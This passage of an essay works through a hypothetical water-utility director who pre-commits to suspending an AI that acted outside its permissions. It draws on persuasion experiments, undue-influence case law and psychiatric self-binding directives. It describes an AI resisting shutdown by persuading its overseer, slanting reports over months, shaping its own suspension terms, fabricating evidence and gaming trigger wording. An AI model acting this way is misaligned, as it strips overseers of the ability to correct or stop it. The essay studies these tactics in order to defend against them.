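| On a signed sheet they handed in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Even writing a note that nobody else would see cut the errors by a third, and writing on an ordinary sheet of paper cut them by three quarters. Deutsch and Gerard were surprised that the unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one. They suspected that students who wrote in ink felt as if others could see the answer. If so, the director should write her judgement where the board will read it and she cannot delete it.

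The students had two advantages over her, though. The group gave them answers without reasons, and the right answer was in front of them. People judging such lines alone rarely make mistakes, so students who stuck to their first answer were almost always right. The experiment could not show how much a written commitment harms someone whose first answer is wrong.

An older study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, shows the danger of seeing an AI's advice before forming a judgment. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The director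 may be vulnerable to the same effect, because the AI will have been right about the pumps for months.

Deciding first does not remove an AI's influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise. On average they moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and this shift seemed to grow under time pressure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, and found that more confident participants were less likely to switch (the odds ratio was 0.58, where 1 would mean no relation), even after allowing for who was right. The study had 27 participants and the analysis was chosen after the fact, so it only hints that a first answer protects people more when they are more confident, even if their confidence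 is unjustified.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) measured how much deciding first can worsen an answer. Seventy doctors worked on difficult diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's view first scored 85 percent, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82, not a significant difference. Doctors' answers without the AI scored 75. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points. When doctors who had answered first revised after seeing the AI's view, those parts of the answer improved in 52 cases and worsened in 12. The AI alone did about as well as either group, so keeping an independent answer often meant keeping a worse one. A written judgement is most useful when the adviser may be wrong or may have an interest in the answer, and the director now has reason to suspect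 both of her AI.

In the same trial, the researchers told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. So if the director's AI can read her note, its account of the valve will no longer be independent of her opinion, and it could tailor its argument to the reasons she gave.

The order in which the director reads things also matters. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people read descriptions of products such as a camera and a dog leash, then read an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after the reviews themselves. They rated the product after each step. The AI summaries had more influence when they came first, while the reviews had about as much influence either way. Participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.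 So the director should read the audit before any account of it by the AI.

She should also write down her reasons as well as her verdict. In three of the experiments that Wood and Quinn pooled, people listed their thoughts between the warning and the message, and their resistance was 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that slow, deliberate thinking can counteract the habit of fixing on the first suggestion. She can still cross out the note an hour later, though.

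### Limiting the conversation

The director could instead weaken the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in their second experiment by making an AI write at the pace of the competitive debaters it faced. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The slowed-down version aimed for 51 words a message and took about 92 seconds to send each. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

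The conversations had as many exchanges as before, but the checkable claims in each dropped from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them fell by roughly half as much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, fast messages may give people less chance to think of objections. That would fit the forewarning studies, where people resisted only if they had a chance to think.

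This is the clearest evidence that a limit on the conversation works. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, who shifted opinions by 9.7 points, and by these figures it kept about 70 percent of its full effect. A director who slows her AI to human speed still faces the equivalent of an excellent human debater who knows the pumps far better than she does.

Twelve claims are also more than she can check before the evening, so a limit on the number of claims might help her more than a limit on words or speed. If the AI could make only three claims, and had to say how someone else could verify each one, she could ring the hospital and send an engineer to the valve. That might improve her ability to tell good advice from bad, which a warning probably does not. This is a conjecture, because Hackenburg and colleagues limited the number of claims only indirectly,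 by limiting length and speed. A limit on claims would also not protect her from three true claims that leave out the important fact.

She could go further and refuse to talk to the AI at all until she has decided. The operators would still need some facts, such as which valves are open, but they can get those from the AI's logs and the instruments. Any such limit is only another resolution, though, because the director can lift it by switching off a message cap or by dropping her rule against talking when she has one more question.

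### Fixing the answer

If the director settles the answer in advance, the conversation can run for as long as she likes. This protection is more robust than the previous two because it does not depend on what she comes to believe.

Persuasion experiments cannot show how well fixing an answer in advance works, because they measure how far people's opinions move, and a fixed answer doesn't stop opinions from moving. Whether the answer holds depends on what the enforcer does when the bound person objects.

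Some researchers already use a version of precommitment with AI. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science in which people must approve certain choices before they can see the resulting estimates. An attractive result cannot sway those choices because it does not exist yet. The paper compares these approval points to precommitment devices. The study did not observe how the researchers made their decisions, so it does not measure how much the approval points contribute.

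A fixed answer prevents the director from using anything she learns afterwards, and it also requires her to describe the decision in advance. She can do that for a choice between suspending and not suspending, but hardly for a question like how far to lower the pressure in each district during a heatwave.

### Giving the decision to someone else

The strongest option is to hand the decision to someone else. The director could authorise her chief engineer to decide about suspension after any bad audit, using the audit and the instrument readings but without hearing the AI's case. Similarly, in clinical trials, a separate committee reviews the results while the trial is still running.

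The engineer, unlike someone bound to a fixed answer, can use judgement. If the auditors have confused two valves, or a main has burst that morning, he can take that into account. He also hasn't talked with the AI, so he doesn't have to recover from its attempts to persuade him.

But keeping the chief engineer away from the AI's arguments is difficult. The AI may have written some of the reports he reads. If its arguments convince the director, she may also repeat them to him when she calls. She gives up more under this option than under the others, because she loses her authority in every case it covers, including those in which the AI never tries to persuade her and she would have decided better than the engineer.

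### Which way to bind

All four options could bind the director either to suspend the AI or to leave it running. She may fear panic more than persuasion. For example, a false alarm in August could frighten her into switching off a good system at the hottest time of the year. To guard against that, she could promise never to suspend the AI between June and September, and have others hold her to it.

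The two promises have very different effects on what she can do later, though they look alike. If she suspends the AI needlessly, she can restore it the next morning, and the damage stops growing. If she has promised not to suspend it and it starts to ignore its permissions, the damage continues until the promise ends. Meanwhile the AI can change the settings, the records and people's opinions of it. It would not need to persuade anyone, because the promise would already have given it the authority that the director was supposed to keep.

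Even without that difference, under the losses assumed earlier, never suspending after a bad audit would lead to an average loss more than 20 times that of always suspending. The better protection against panic is to reduce the losses from a needless suspension, which the manual drills already help to do.

The argument depends on the suspension being reversible, but sometimes it isn't. For example, the AI might be halfway through lowering the pressure in a long pipe, where an abrupt halt could cause a surge that bursts it. An operation like that has to reach a safe point before anyone takes over.

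A suspension can also have irreversible effects if it lasts too long. Suppose the operators can keep the reservoirs full for two days but not for two weeks. If the pressure then fails, contaminated groundwater may leak into the pipes, and restarting the AI will not help people who have already drunk it. Deleting the AI differs from suspending it because the utility could lose both the system and the best evidence of what it did to the valve.

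The clearest case is closing the city's main, which the first clause leaves out. The AI might try to talk her into closing it, perhaps with an alarming and false account of contamination, so she would want the opposite commitment, to leave the main open until someone else has tested the water. In both cases, she should bind herself to whichever act leaves her more choices afterwards. With an AI that has exceeded its permissions, this will usually mean stopping it, but she has to check that for each order separately.

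A commitment not to interrupt the AI can be reasonable if it covers a single dangerous step and ends soon. It needs a time limit that the AI cannot extend. Otherwise the AI could put off its suspension indefinitely by always being in the middle of such a step. The operators should list these steps in advance, with the longest time each can take.

For suspension, the director decides to fix the answer in advance. Writing her judgement down and slowing the AI would both help, but she would still be deciding under its influence, and with these stakes even a small chance of being wrongly persuaded is too much. Giving the decision to the chief engineer would protect her too, but she doesn't need his judgement for a choice that is so easy to reverse, and she would rather keep her authority over everything else.

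She uses the weaker measures for the decision that remains open, which is when to put the AI back in service. Its case gets a hearing there, after the operators have taken over the pumps. If the valve really was sticking, the AI can still show this and return to work sooner, so it has a reason to offer evidence that others can check. She adds a second clause:

> I will suspend the AI before I hear its case, and nothing it tells me will change that. The operators will first let it finish any step on their list of operations that are dangerous to interrupt, but only up to the time limit on the list. Once they are running the pumps, I will read the audit and write in the log whether I think the AI should return to service, how sure I am and why. The AI will not be able to read that entry. I will then read its case, which may make at most three claims, all of which someone else must be able to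 check. Its case may affect when it returns to service. I make no promise to keep it running.

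## Drafting before the AI can influence the draft

The director's two clauses guard against what the AI will tell her in June, but not against what it told her before she wrote them. The operators last ran the pumps by hand fourteen months before the June audit, so by April she had been relying on the AI for about a year. Odysseus, by contrast, gave his orders before he could hear the Sirens.

Suppose the AI wants to stay in service and writes most of the reports she reads. Without bringing up suspension, it can describe at length each alarm that proved harmless, pass quickly over the rest, and mention now and then what the operators' mistakes used to cost. After a year of this, she might put the chance that a suspension would be a mistake at 60 percent instead of 30, and the cost of a needless one at £3 million instead of £1 million. She would then conclude in good faith that she didn't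 need a contract, because binding would be the better choice only if she expected the AI to talk her out of more than about 40 percent of the suspensions the city needed, up from 3.9 percent under her earlier estimates.

If she wrote a contract anyway, it could do harm. Her second clause lets the AI finish any operation listed as dangerous to interrupt. If the AI supplied that list, with generous time limits, she would be bound by terms the AI had shaped, and they would slow her down even after she had seen through the reports.

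### Influence that looks like good advice

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) predicts that a powerful AI with its own goals will be right about most things, so believing it will usually be in the listener's interest. It argues that people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch.

The essay's example is a busy politician who once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI says a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser is hardly ever at work, a think-tank report criticizes his advice on foreign policy, and constituents send angry emails about an issue he had advised ignoring. The report and some of the emails are AI fabrications. When the politician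 asks for evidence against the accusation, the AI presents the weakest it can find. The essay adds that an AI may not need to lie, because it can highlight some evidence and ignore the rest.

A commenter replied that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter thought the essay described a temptation to defer to a competent adviser, and considered that a different problem from persuasion. The author answered that an AI would reach many more decision-makers than a human adviser can, and would filter much of what they read.

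The commenter's description fits the director well. If the AI had argued her out of an opinion, she could try to recover it. But if she has deferred to the AI about the pumps for a year, she may never have formed her own opinion, and she needs another source of facts.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The essay describes a hypothetical scenario involving AIs that outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested gradual influence with existing models. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks. Over the next eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. They instructed it to raise the subject briefly,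 at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally.

The covert arguments shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations compared with an unmodified chatbot. Another group used the unmodified chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which shifted views by 0.36 standard deviations. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 points with the open persuasion.

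One reason for the difference is that the chatbot had few natural chances to bring up basic income. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the covert group still never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Low exposure doesn't explain the whole difference, since even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

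Some participants in the covert group seem to have noticed. The group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less inclined to keep using it, but trusted it about as much as other users did.

This is good evidence against the broadest version of the worry. An AI that slips an opinion into conversations about other things doesn't seem to change people's minds much in two months. But nearly all the director's conversations with her AI are about the pumps, so it wouldn't have to work its opinion into conversations about something else. The experiment also didn't test what happens when people depend on the AI for information. The voters could read about basic income elsewhere, while the director depends on the AI for much of what she knows about the system she may have to suspend.

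The study also provides little evidence about how influence builds up. Velez and colleagues found that the covert arguments worked no better on the third of participants with the most predicted openings than on the third with the fewest. But the first group averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the second 0.78, a difference too small to show what several hundred conversations would do.

More capable models might also be more persuasive. Only 28 percent of participants ever switched from the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, to the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test of single open conversations about basic income, Sonnet shifted views by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. It is unknown whether that advantage would carry over to covert influence.

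So the director cannot reliably estimate how much a year of reports has changed her views. She can still take precautions, and courts have long dealt with people who willingly signed something after someone they trusted had shaped what they wanted.

### How the law protects the moment of signing

Lawyers call the problem undue influence. The rules on wills in England and Wales would be little help to the director. The Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) explains that undue influence invalidates a will only if it amounts to coercion, meaning pressure that overpowered the person's mind "without convincing them it was what they wanted to do". Persuasion by an AI that had convinced the director would not count. Whoever challenges the will must prove coercion, usually from circumstantial evidence. The Law Commission wants courts to be able to infer undue influence when there are reasonable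 grounds to suspect it, so that the will's defenders would have to show that the person decided freely. In June 2026, a minister told Parliament that the government was still considering the report (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026).

The law gives more protection to people who make gifts or contracts during their lifetime. In the leading case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided eight appeals together, each involving a wife who had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, explained that courts look at how a person came to want the transaction. Influence can be undue without threats or overt persuasion, because someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes.

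A wife who claims undue influence must normally show that she trusted her husband with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court can then infer undue influence unless there is satisfactory evidence against it. In some relationships, such as doctor and patient or solicitor and client, courts presume that one side had influence over the other. The transaction must still call for an explanation, because otherwise even ordinary gifts, such as a child's birthday present to a parent, would be suspect.

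Independent advice is the usual remedy. Lord Nicholls said that a solicitor should, at a minimum, meet the wife face to face without her husband, explain the documents and how much she could lose, tell her that the decision is hers alone, and check that she wants to go ahead. He quoted an earlier judge's view that the advice must be "removed entirely from the suspected atmosphere" but need not amount to approval. The wife can still sign a deal that her solicitor thinks unwise.

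A bank has to take precautions whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, whatever the bank knows about the marriage. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) and extended it to joint loans that partly pay off one partner's own debts. The director could make review automatic too, so that it doesn't depend on her noticing that something is wrong.

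The House of Lords did not expect advice to solve every problem. Lord Nicholls pointed out that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone else's influence, and that solicitors are poorly equipped to detect this.

California is stricter about who writes the document. Under *Probate Code section 21380*, courts presume that a gift to the document's drafter results from fraud or undue influence. FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code* shows that this presumption is conclusive, so the drafter cannot rebut it with evidence. *Probate Code section 21384* exempts the gift if an independent lawyer counsels the giver with no beneficiary present and certifies that the gift is genuine. The drafter generally cannot provide that certificate. *Probate Code section 21370* defines an independent lawyer as one with no legal, business, financial, professional or personal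 relationship with the beneficiary.

An AI that helped write the terms of its own suspension would be in much the same position as a lawyer who writes himself into a client's will, although the director is not giving anything away and no court is likely to review her contract. She can also borrow the idea of a transaction that calls for an explanation. If a clause makes suspension slower or less likely, she should be able to justify it without relying on the AI.

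### Rules for the draft

The best time to write the contract was before the AI went into service. A contract written then would still have had faults, because nobody yet knew what permissions the AI would end up with or how it might misuse them, and the utility had probably already heard the supplier's sales pitch. The director has missed that date, so her best substitute is whatever the utility wrote before it gave the AI control of the pumps, such as a purchasing document that lists reasons for switching the system off. If her April text is more lenient than that document, she should find out why. She can also revise her text before each new version of the AI or each extension of its permissions, although her trust in the old version will probably carry over to the new one.

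A person can easily write the contract without the AI, but will find it much harder to gather the facts without it. In the essay's example, the politician sees six other sources confirm the accusation, but all of them trace back in some way to the same AI. The list of dangerous operations is the weak point in the director's contract, because after a year the AI probably has the best information on how long each one takes. The operators can time some of them on days when they run the pumps by hand. For the others, she may have to use the AI's figures and mark them as unchecked. She also gives up the AI's help with the draft, and it might have spotted a real gap.

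She should write down her reasons for each clause so that a later reader can tell which reasons still hold. But if the AI has misled her, she will record mistaken reasons as sincerely as sound ones. Noting the source of each fact is a better safeguard, because someone else can look up the overtime bill behind her £1 million estimate. Like her log entry, these notes should be kept where the AI cannot read them.

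Someone who does not use the AI should then review the draft. An engineer from a neighbouring utility that still runs its pumps by hand would be a good choice, if she has no ties to the AI's supplier. She and the director should meet in private, with no AI assistant taking notes. Like the solicitor, the engineer can advise the director but not overrule her.

However, an outsider may not know what to ask. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1928), an elderly woman gave her nephew almost everything she owned. Her solicitor established that she understood the gift and was acting freely, but did not ask enough to learn how much of her property it included, and the court set the gift aside. As *Fiduciary Relationships* explains, independent advice counts only if the adviser knows all the relevant circumstances. The engineer therefore needs the audits and instrument logs as well as the draft.

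Reviews can also become a formality. The Law Society's *Undue influence* reports that many negligence claims arose because solicitors treated their part in such transactions as little more than a formality. Having to list what she would change will at least make it harder for the engineer to sign without reading.

Finally, the director should reread the contract on fixed dates, so that neither the AI nor a run of good months determines when she reconsiders it. This will catch outdated terms. But each time she will have read another six months of the AI's reports, so the rereading could bring in the influence she tried to keep out of the draft. Keeping every version helps somewhat, because comparing them may reveal a drift, made up of small concessions, that she would miss in any one revision. But she still won't be able to tell from them whether the AI has misled her or has earned her trust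 by being reliable. The engineer should therefore take part each time, and the contract should stay in force if the director misses a date.

She adds a third clause:

> The AI will take no part in writing or revising this commitment or be able to read my notes on it, which will give my reasons for each clause and the source of every fact. If a clause makes suspension slower or less likely, someone must check the facts behind it without using the AI. Before I sign, an engineer who does not use the AI and has no ties to its supplier will read the audits, the logs and this text, discuss them with me in private, and list in writing what she would change. I will make the final decision. We will repeat this every April and October, and before the AI is upgraded or given new permissions. If we miss a date, the commitment stays in force.

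## Writing the trigger and the instruction: the psychiatric model

The director's first clause takes effect "if an audit finds that the AI has acted outside its permissions". That seems clear enough in April, but by June the AI may have given her reasons to doubt that the clause covers the valve. Psychiatric patients face a similar problem when they write self-binding directives, which ask for treatment even if they later refuse it. The patient has to describe the crisis so that other people can recognise it when the patient will probably deny it.

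Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, describe a patient they call P, a 48-year-old former electrician. His illness causes episodes of mania, a state of relentless energy and elation in which people lose their inhibitions and doubts. He has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one episode he lost his car and everything in his flat, including the bed. His family can see an episode coming and often tells his doctors. But at that stage P resists treatment and appears to have things under control, so the doctors usually judge that he does not qualify for compulsory treatment. By the time he qualifies, his situation is much worse.

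P wants his doctors to admit him at the start of an episode, "even if I seem to still have some control". To help them recognise the start, he has listed his early signs: speaking fast, irritability, grandiose ideas, "bible-bashing", travelling and talking about philosophical questions. Some of these would not suggest illness in another person, but P knows from long experience that they come before an episode. When Gergel and Owen wrote, however, such a list was not legally binding in England or almost anywhere else.

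### How a Dutch directive works

The Netherlands was an exception. The government argued that a self-binding law would let patients keep control of their treatment by allowing doctors to step in before the patients met the legal test of danger (Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, 2006). In the bill's explanatory memorandum, it added that patients would have to describe exactly what they were binding themselves to, so that nobody could later dispute what the description meant (Officiële bekendmakingen). The scheme began in 2008, and hardly anyone used it. Gergel and Owen blame the number and complexity of its safeguards, and *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) argues that too many detailed rules threaten the power that such a law is supposed to give patients.

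A new act on compulsory mental health care replaced the scheme in 2020. Under the text from Officiële bekendmakingen, anyone aged sixteen or over can make a directive if they are able to judge their own interests in the matter reasonably well. They write it together with the clinician responsible for their care, and a relative or an independent patients' adviser can help. The directive must state:

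- the circumstances in which the patient must receive compulsory care
- which kinds of care clinicians may then give, and for how long at most
- the circumstances in which the compulsory care ends
- how long the directive itself remains valid
- which relatives or friends the clinicians should contact

An independent doctor, or another expert from an approved category, then states in writing whether the patient is capable of making the decision. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director all sign, and copies go to the care provider and the public prosecutor, among others. The patient can change or withdraw the directive before it expires only by repeating these steps, including the capacity check, so tearing it up during a manic episode does not cancel it.

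The patient writes the trigger, but other people decide whether it has happened. Typically a partner or friend notices the behaviour the directive describes (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). Anyone can report a concern to the municipality, and a clinician or police officer can go directly to the public prosecutor. The prosecutor brings in a medical director, who obtains a statement from a psychiatrist who has not treated the patient in the past year. If the prosecutor thinks the legal criteria are met, the case goes to a judge with the directive attached. The judge hears the patient and must rule within three working days, compared with three weeks for an ordinary petition. The first authorisation can last up to six months.

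The judge applies the same criteria as in other cases of compulsory care. The patient's behaviour must be leading to serious harm because of a mental disorder, voluntary care must be impossible, and the compulsory care must be proportionate, likely to work and the least burdensome effective option. Formally, then, the patient's own trigger does not replace the legal one, even though directives were meant to allow early treatment.

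Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients with directives, thirteen professionals and a policy expert for *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. They recruited professionals who had worked with directives and found the patients through those professionals, so the participants probably liked the idea. One psychiatrist believed that a directive had let him plan treatment before his patient met the criterion of serious harm. But most of the problems participants described came from the trigger or the instruction that followed it.

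One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but the patient admitted that normal excitement was hard to tell from mild mania. Another patient's sister, who had been there for an earlier episode, called the clinic to say that things were going wrong. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and found no problem. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister was right.

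Other directives failed even though nobody disputed the trigger. A crisis can go "from zero to one hundred" before anyone has started the paperwork. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed on treatment, but the authorisation did not arrive within three days. One woman's directive asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team took a week to tell the ward about it, so she went without. A psychiatrist worried that if a patient's chosen drug was unavailable, the whole plan would lapse and the doctors would have to apply for an ordinary court order.

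The best wording came from a patient whose directive provided for immediate admission and treatment with named drugs if she developed manic symptoms or reduced or stopped her medication. She might well dispute a judgement that she had manic symptoms, but others could check whether she had stopped taking her tablets, for instance by counting them. Participants also said that directives improve with use. One woman had added detail after each episode, as she learned which drugs suited her.

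Van Melle and colleagues want courts to act faster than a typical crisis develops. They support a procedure in which the treating psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts jointly ask for the directive to take effect, and a judge hears the patient and decides within 24 hours.

### Where a directive is only advice

Most places give these documents less force. Gloeckler, Scholten and colleagues, in *An International Comparison of Psychiatric Advance Directive Policy*, rank eleven jurisdictions by how binding their directives are. At one end, in the Australian state of Victoria, a directive guides clinicians but doesn't bind them. Directives at the other end bind in two different ways. In Germany a directive binds the doctors, who must respect a refusal of treatment even if they think it unwise. In the Netherlands and Washington State it can bind the author, who consents in advance to treatment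 they may later refuse. The director's contract is like the Dutch and Washington documents.

Switzerland lies in between. Swiss doctors must normally follow an advance directive. After an involuntary commitment, however, they need only take its psychiatric instructions into account, as *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) points out. Those instructions are therefore not binding in the situation for which many people would write them.

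Appel (2024), in *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, finds much the same in the United States. American courts were long hostile to self-binding agreements. A New York law of 1857 let people with alcohol problems commit themselves to an asylum for a year, but when a patient named Walter Baker wanted to leave early, the state's Supreme Court ordered his release. Many states now have laws on psychiatric directives, but with broad exceptions. In Minnesota, patients can consent in advance to intrusive treatment, but if they refuse it when the time comes, it cannot go ahead without the usual hearings and a court order.

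In New Jersey, doctors need not follow a directive if doing so would endanger the life or health of the patient or someone else. This rule is humane, but a similar exception would weaken the director's contract. If she promised to suspend the AI "unless suspension would endanger the public", she would be obliged to suspend it only if she already thought it safe to do so, and in June the AI argues that it isn't safe because of the hospital and the heatwave. If she wants exceptions, she has to write them as facts that someone can check, like the list of operations that are dangerous to interrupt.

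### Evidence on ordinary and self-binding directives

The strongest evidence comes from ordinary psychiatric advance directives, in which people record how they want doctors to treat them but do not ask anyone to overrule them later. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known recent trial, in which peer workers, who have had mental illness themselves, helped people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar I disorder write their directives. According to *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness*, an economic evaluation of the same trial, researchers followed participants for twelve months after forty psychiatrists referred them from seven facilities in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. Participants with peer-supported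 directives had significantly fewer compulsory admissions. Because they received the document and the peer worker's help together, the trial does not show how much the wording contributed.

Appel also summarises two meta-analyses, which found that advance statements reduced involuntary commitments by 25 and 23 percent. An American study compared 147 people who completed a directive with 92 who did not. Those who completed one had about half the odds of coercive treatment, such as handcuffs or forced medication. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the study is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

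These results are not evidence for self-binding directives, which have a different aim from ordinary ones. A compulsory admission counts as a failure in the trials, but P would see a prompt one as proof that his directive had worked. A trial of ordinary directives cannot show whether self-binding ones reduce compulsory care overall. They might, either by shortening it or because, as some of the Dutch participants said, having the document leads people to accept treatment voluntarily.

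There is much less evidence on self-binding directives themselves. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the academic literature and found 50 articles that gave reasons for or against them. Only seven contained any empirical evidence, and only one included a full clinical case study.

| Reason | Articles that mention it, out of 50 |
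|---|---|
| For: promotes the patient's autonomy | 38 |
| For: improves wellbeing and reduces harm | 24 |
| Against: diminishes the patient's autonomy | 26 |
| Against: too difficult to put into practice | 21 |
| Against: mental capacity is hard to assess | 18 |

The reviewers counted every reason an article mentioned, whether or not the article endorsed it. The counts, 38 against 26, therefore show what scholars have discussed and don't measure support for either side. Scholars' concerns go beyond principle, since nearly half of the articles raise practical difficulties, such as failing to foresee how a crisis will unfold.

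Patients seem keener on self-binding directives than the scholars are. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The survey asked whether it was a good idea to have a statement that one's advance care plan should stand even if one no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the study, 77 percent said yes, 13 percent were unsure and 10 percent said no. Only 5.6 percent of the mailing list completed a questionnaire, so people interested in planning ahead may be overrepresented. The question also began by saying that some people thought such a statement was a good idea, and it did not mention compulsory treatment.

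Gergel and colleagues analysed 565 people's written explanations of their views on self-binding, which 463 supported. Among these supporters, 89 percent said their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill. Most described a definite change, and some said they became a different person. Of the 65 who rejected self-binding, 40 percent said that a person's thinking during an episode can also be valid, and about half had practical worries, such as the plan going out of date.

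Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, report that the new Dutch act has not yet reduced coercion, which was one of its main aims, and that critics have called it a "bureaucratic monster". But so few Dutch patients have directives that we can learn almost nothing from these more recent national figures about whether self-binding works. The director can use the psychiatrists' experience of what goes wrong with a trigger, but she can't rely on psychiatry for proof that binding oneself leads to better outcomes.

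### Where the comparison with illness fails

P's directive is based on a pattern that he and the people around him have seen many times. Mania usually builds gradually, shows in a person's speech and behaviour, and then passes. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97 percent of patients admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about their treatment. Patients often regain that capacity in about a month and can then judge whether the treatment was right.

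None of this holds for the director. If the AI talks her out of suspending it, she will not speak faster or sleep less. She will be calm, have the hospital's pressure readings to hand, and would pass any test of capacity. She may also be right to believe the AI, and may go on believing it for years rather than recover.

The two cases are more alike from the inside. P says that during an episode everything seems so real that he thinks he is well and everybody else has got the diagnosis wrong. The director will be just as sure of herself. But P's family can see that something has changed, whereas her colleagues will see a director who has looked into the matter and changed her mind, which good directors sometimes do.

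Suppose she copied P anyway and wrote that the contract takes effect when she shows her own early signs, which might be defending the AI, quoting its figures or asking for more time. She would do these things whether the AI had misled her or told the truth, so the signs would only give her colleagues an excuse to treat every defence of the AI as a symptom. Most of the patients who supported self-binding did so because illness distorts their thinking in a way they recognise afterwards. Their support does not extend to a person whose thinking shows no such change, and whether anyone may overrule such a person is a separate question.

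The director also lacks P's experience. She has never had to suspend the AI, and if it has ever misled her, she does not know it. A factsheet from Fivoor (2020), a Dutch care provider, recommends self-binding directives mainly for patients whose condition fluctuates and who have had care before and formed preferences about it. The director can learn something second-hand from the utility's past audits and from other utilities that have had to switch off a system, and the manual drills will show her what a suspension is like. But she will have to guess how the AI would argue, and she should expect her first version to have gaps that only a real case will reveal.

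Finally, an AI that knows the trigger could stay just short of it, or tamper with the evidence that would set it off. Mania can't adapt in this way, so P won't start talking slowly just because fast speech is on his list. If the AI stays away from forbidden commands to avoid being suspended, the utility gets what it wanted. But the AI may look for another way to the same end. The easiest would be to have the rules changed in advance, perhaps by suggesting in May that the valve be added to its permissions to save the operators some work. This is a good reason to keep the director's third clause, which provides for an outside review before the AI gets new permissions.

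### Writing the trigger

For all these reasons, the director's trigger has to be an event outside her own head. To see how much depends on the wording, suppose that in April she had written this instead:

> If the AI behaves in a seriously unsafe way, or if I seem to have come under its influence, I will suspend it.

In June the AI could get around this in a few sentences. It could point out that nothing burst and that the change to the valve protected the hospital, so leaving the valve alone would have been the unsafe choice. As for influence, it could remind her that she rang the hospital to check its account and that the account was correct. All of this might be true, and she could accept it all and still believe she was keeping her promise. To apply the words "seriously unsafe", she has to judge whether the AI ought to be suspended, which is the judgement she was trying to keep out of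 the conversation.

Her actual first clause is much better because it depends on an audit and on permissions, but it still leaves room for argument. If the AI has a general instruction to maintain supply to the hospital, it could say that this covered the valve. It could also say that the valve was missing from its permissions only through a clerical error, that an operator approved the change on the Monday after, or that the auditors' report is a draft. Each of these arguments is simple to rule out if she thinks of it in April. The permissions should be a written list of equipment and settings, with anything not on the list forbidden. Whether the trigger has happened should depend on the list as it stood when the AI sent the command, and not on the AI's reasons, the outcome or any later approval, although these may matter a good deal when she decides about its return to service.

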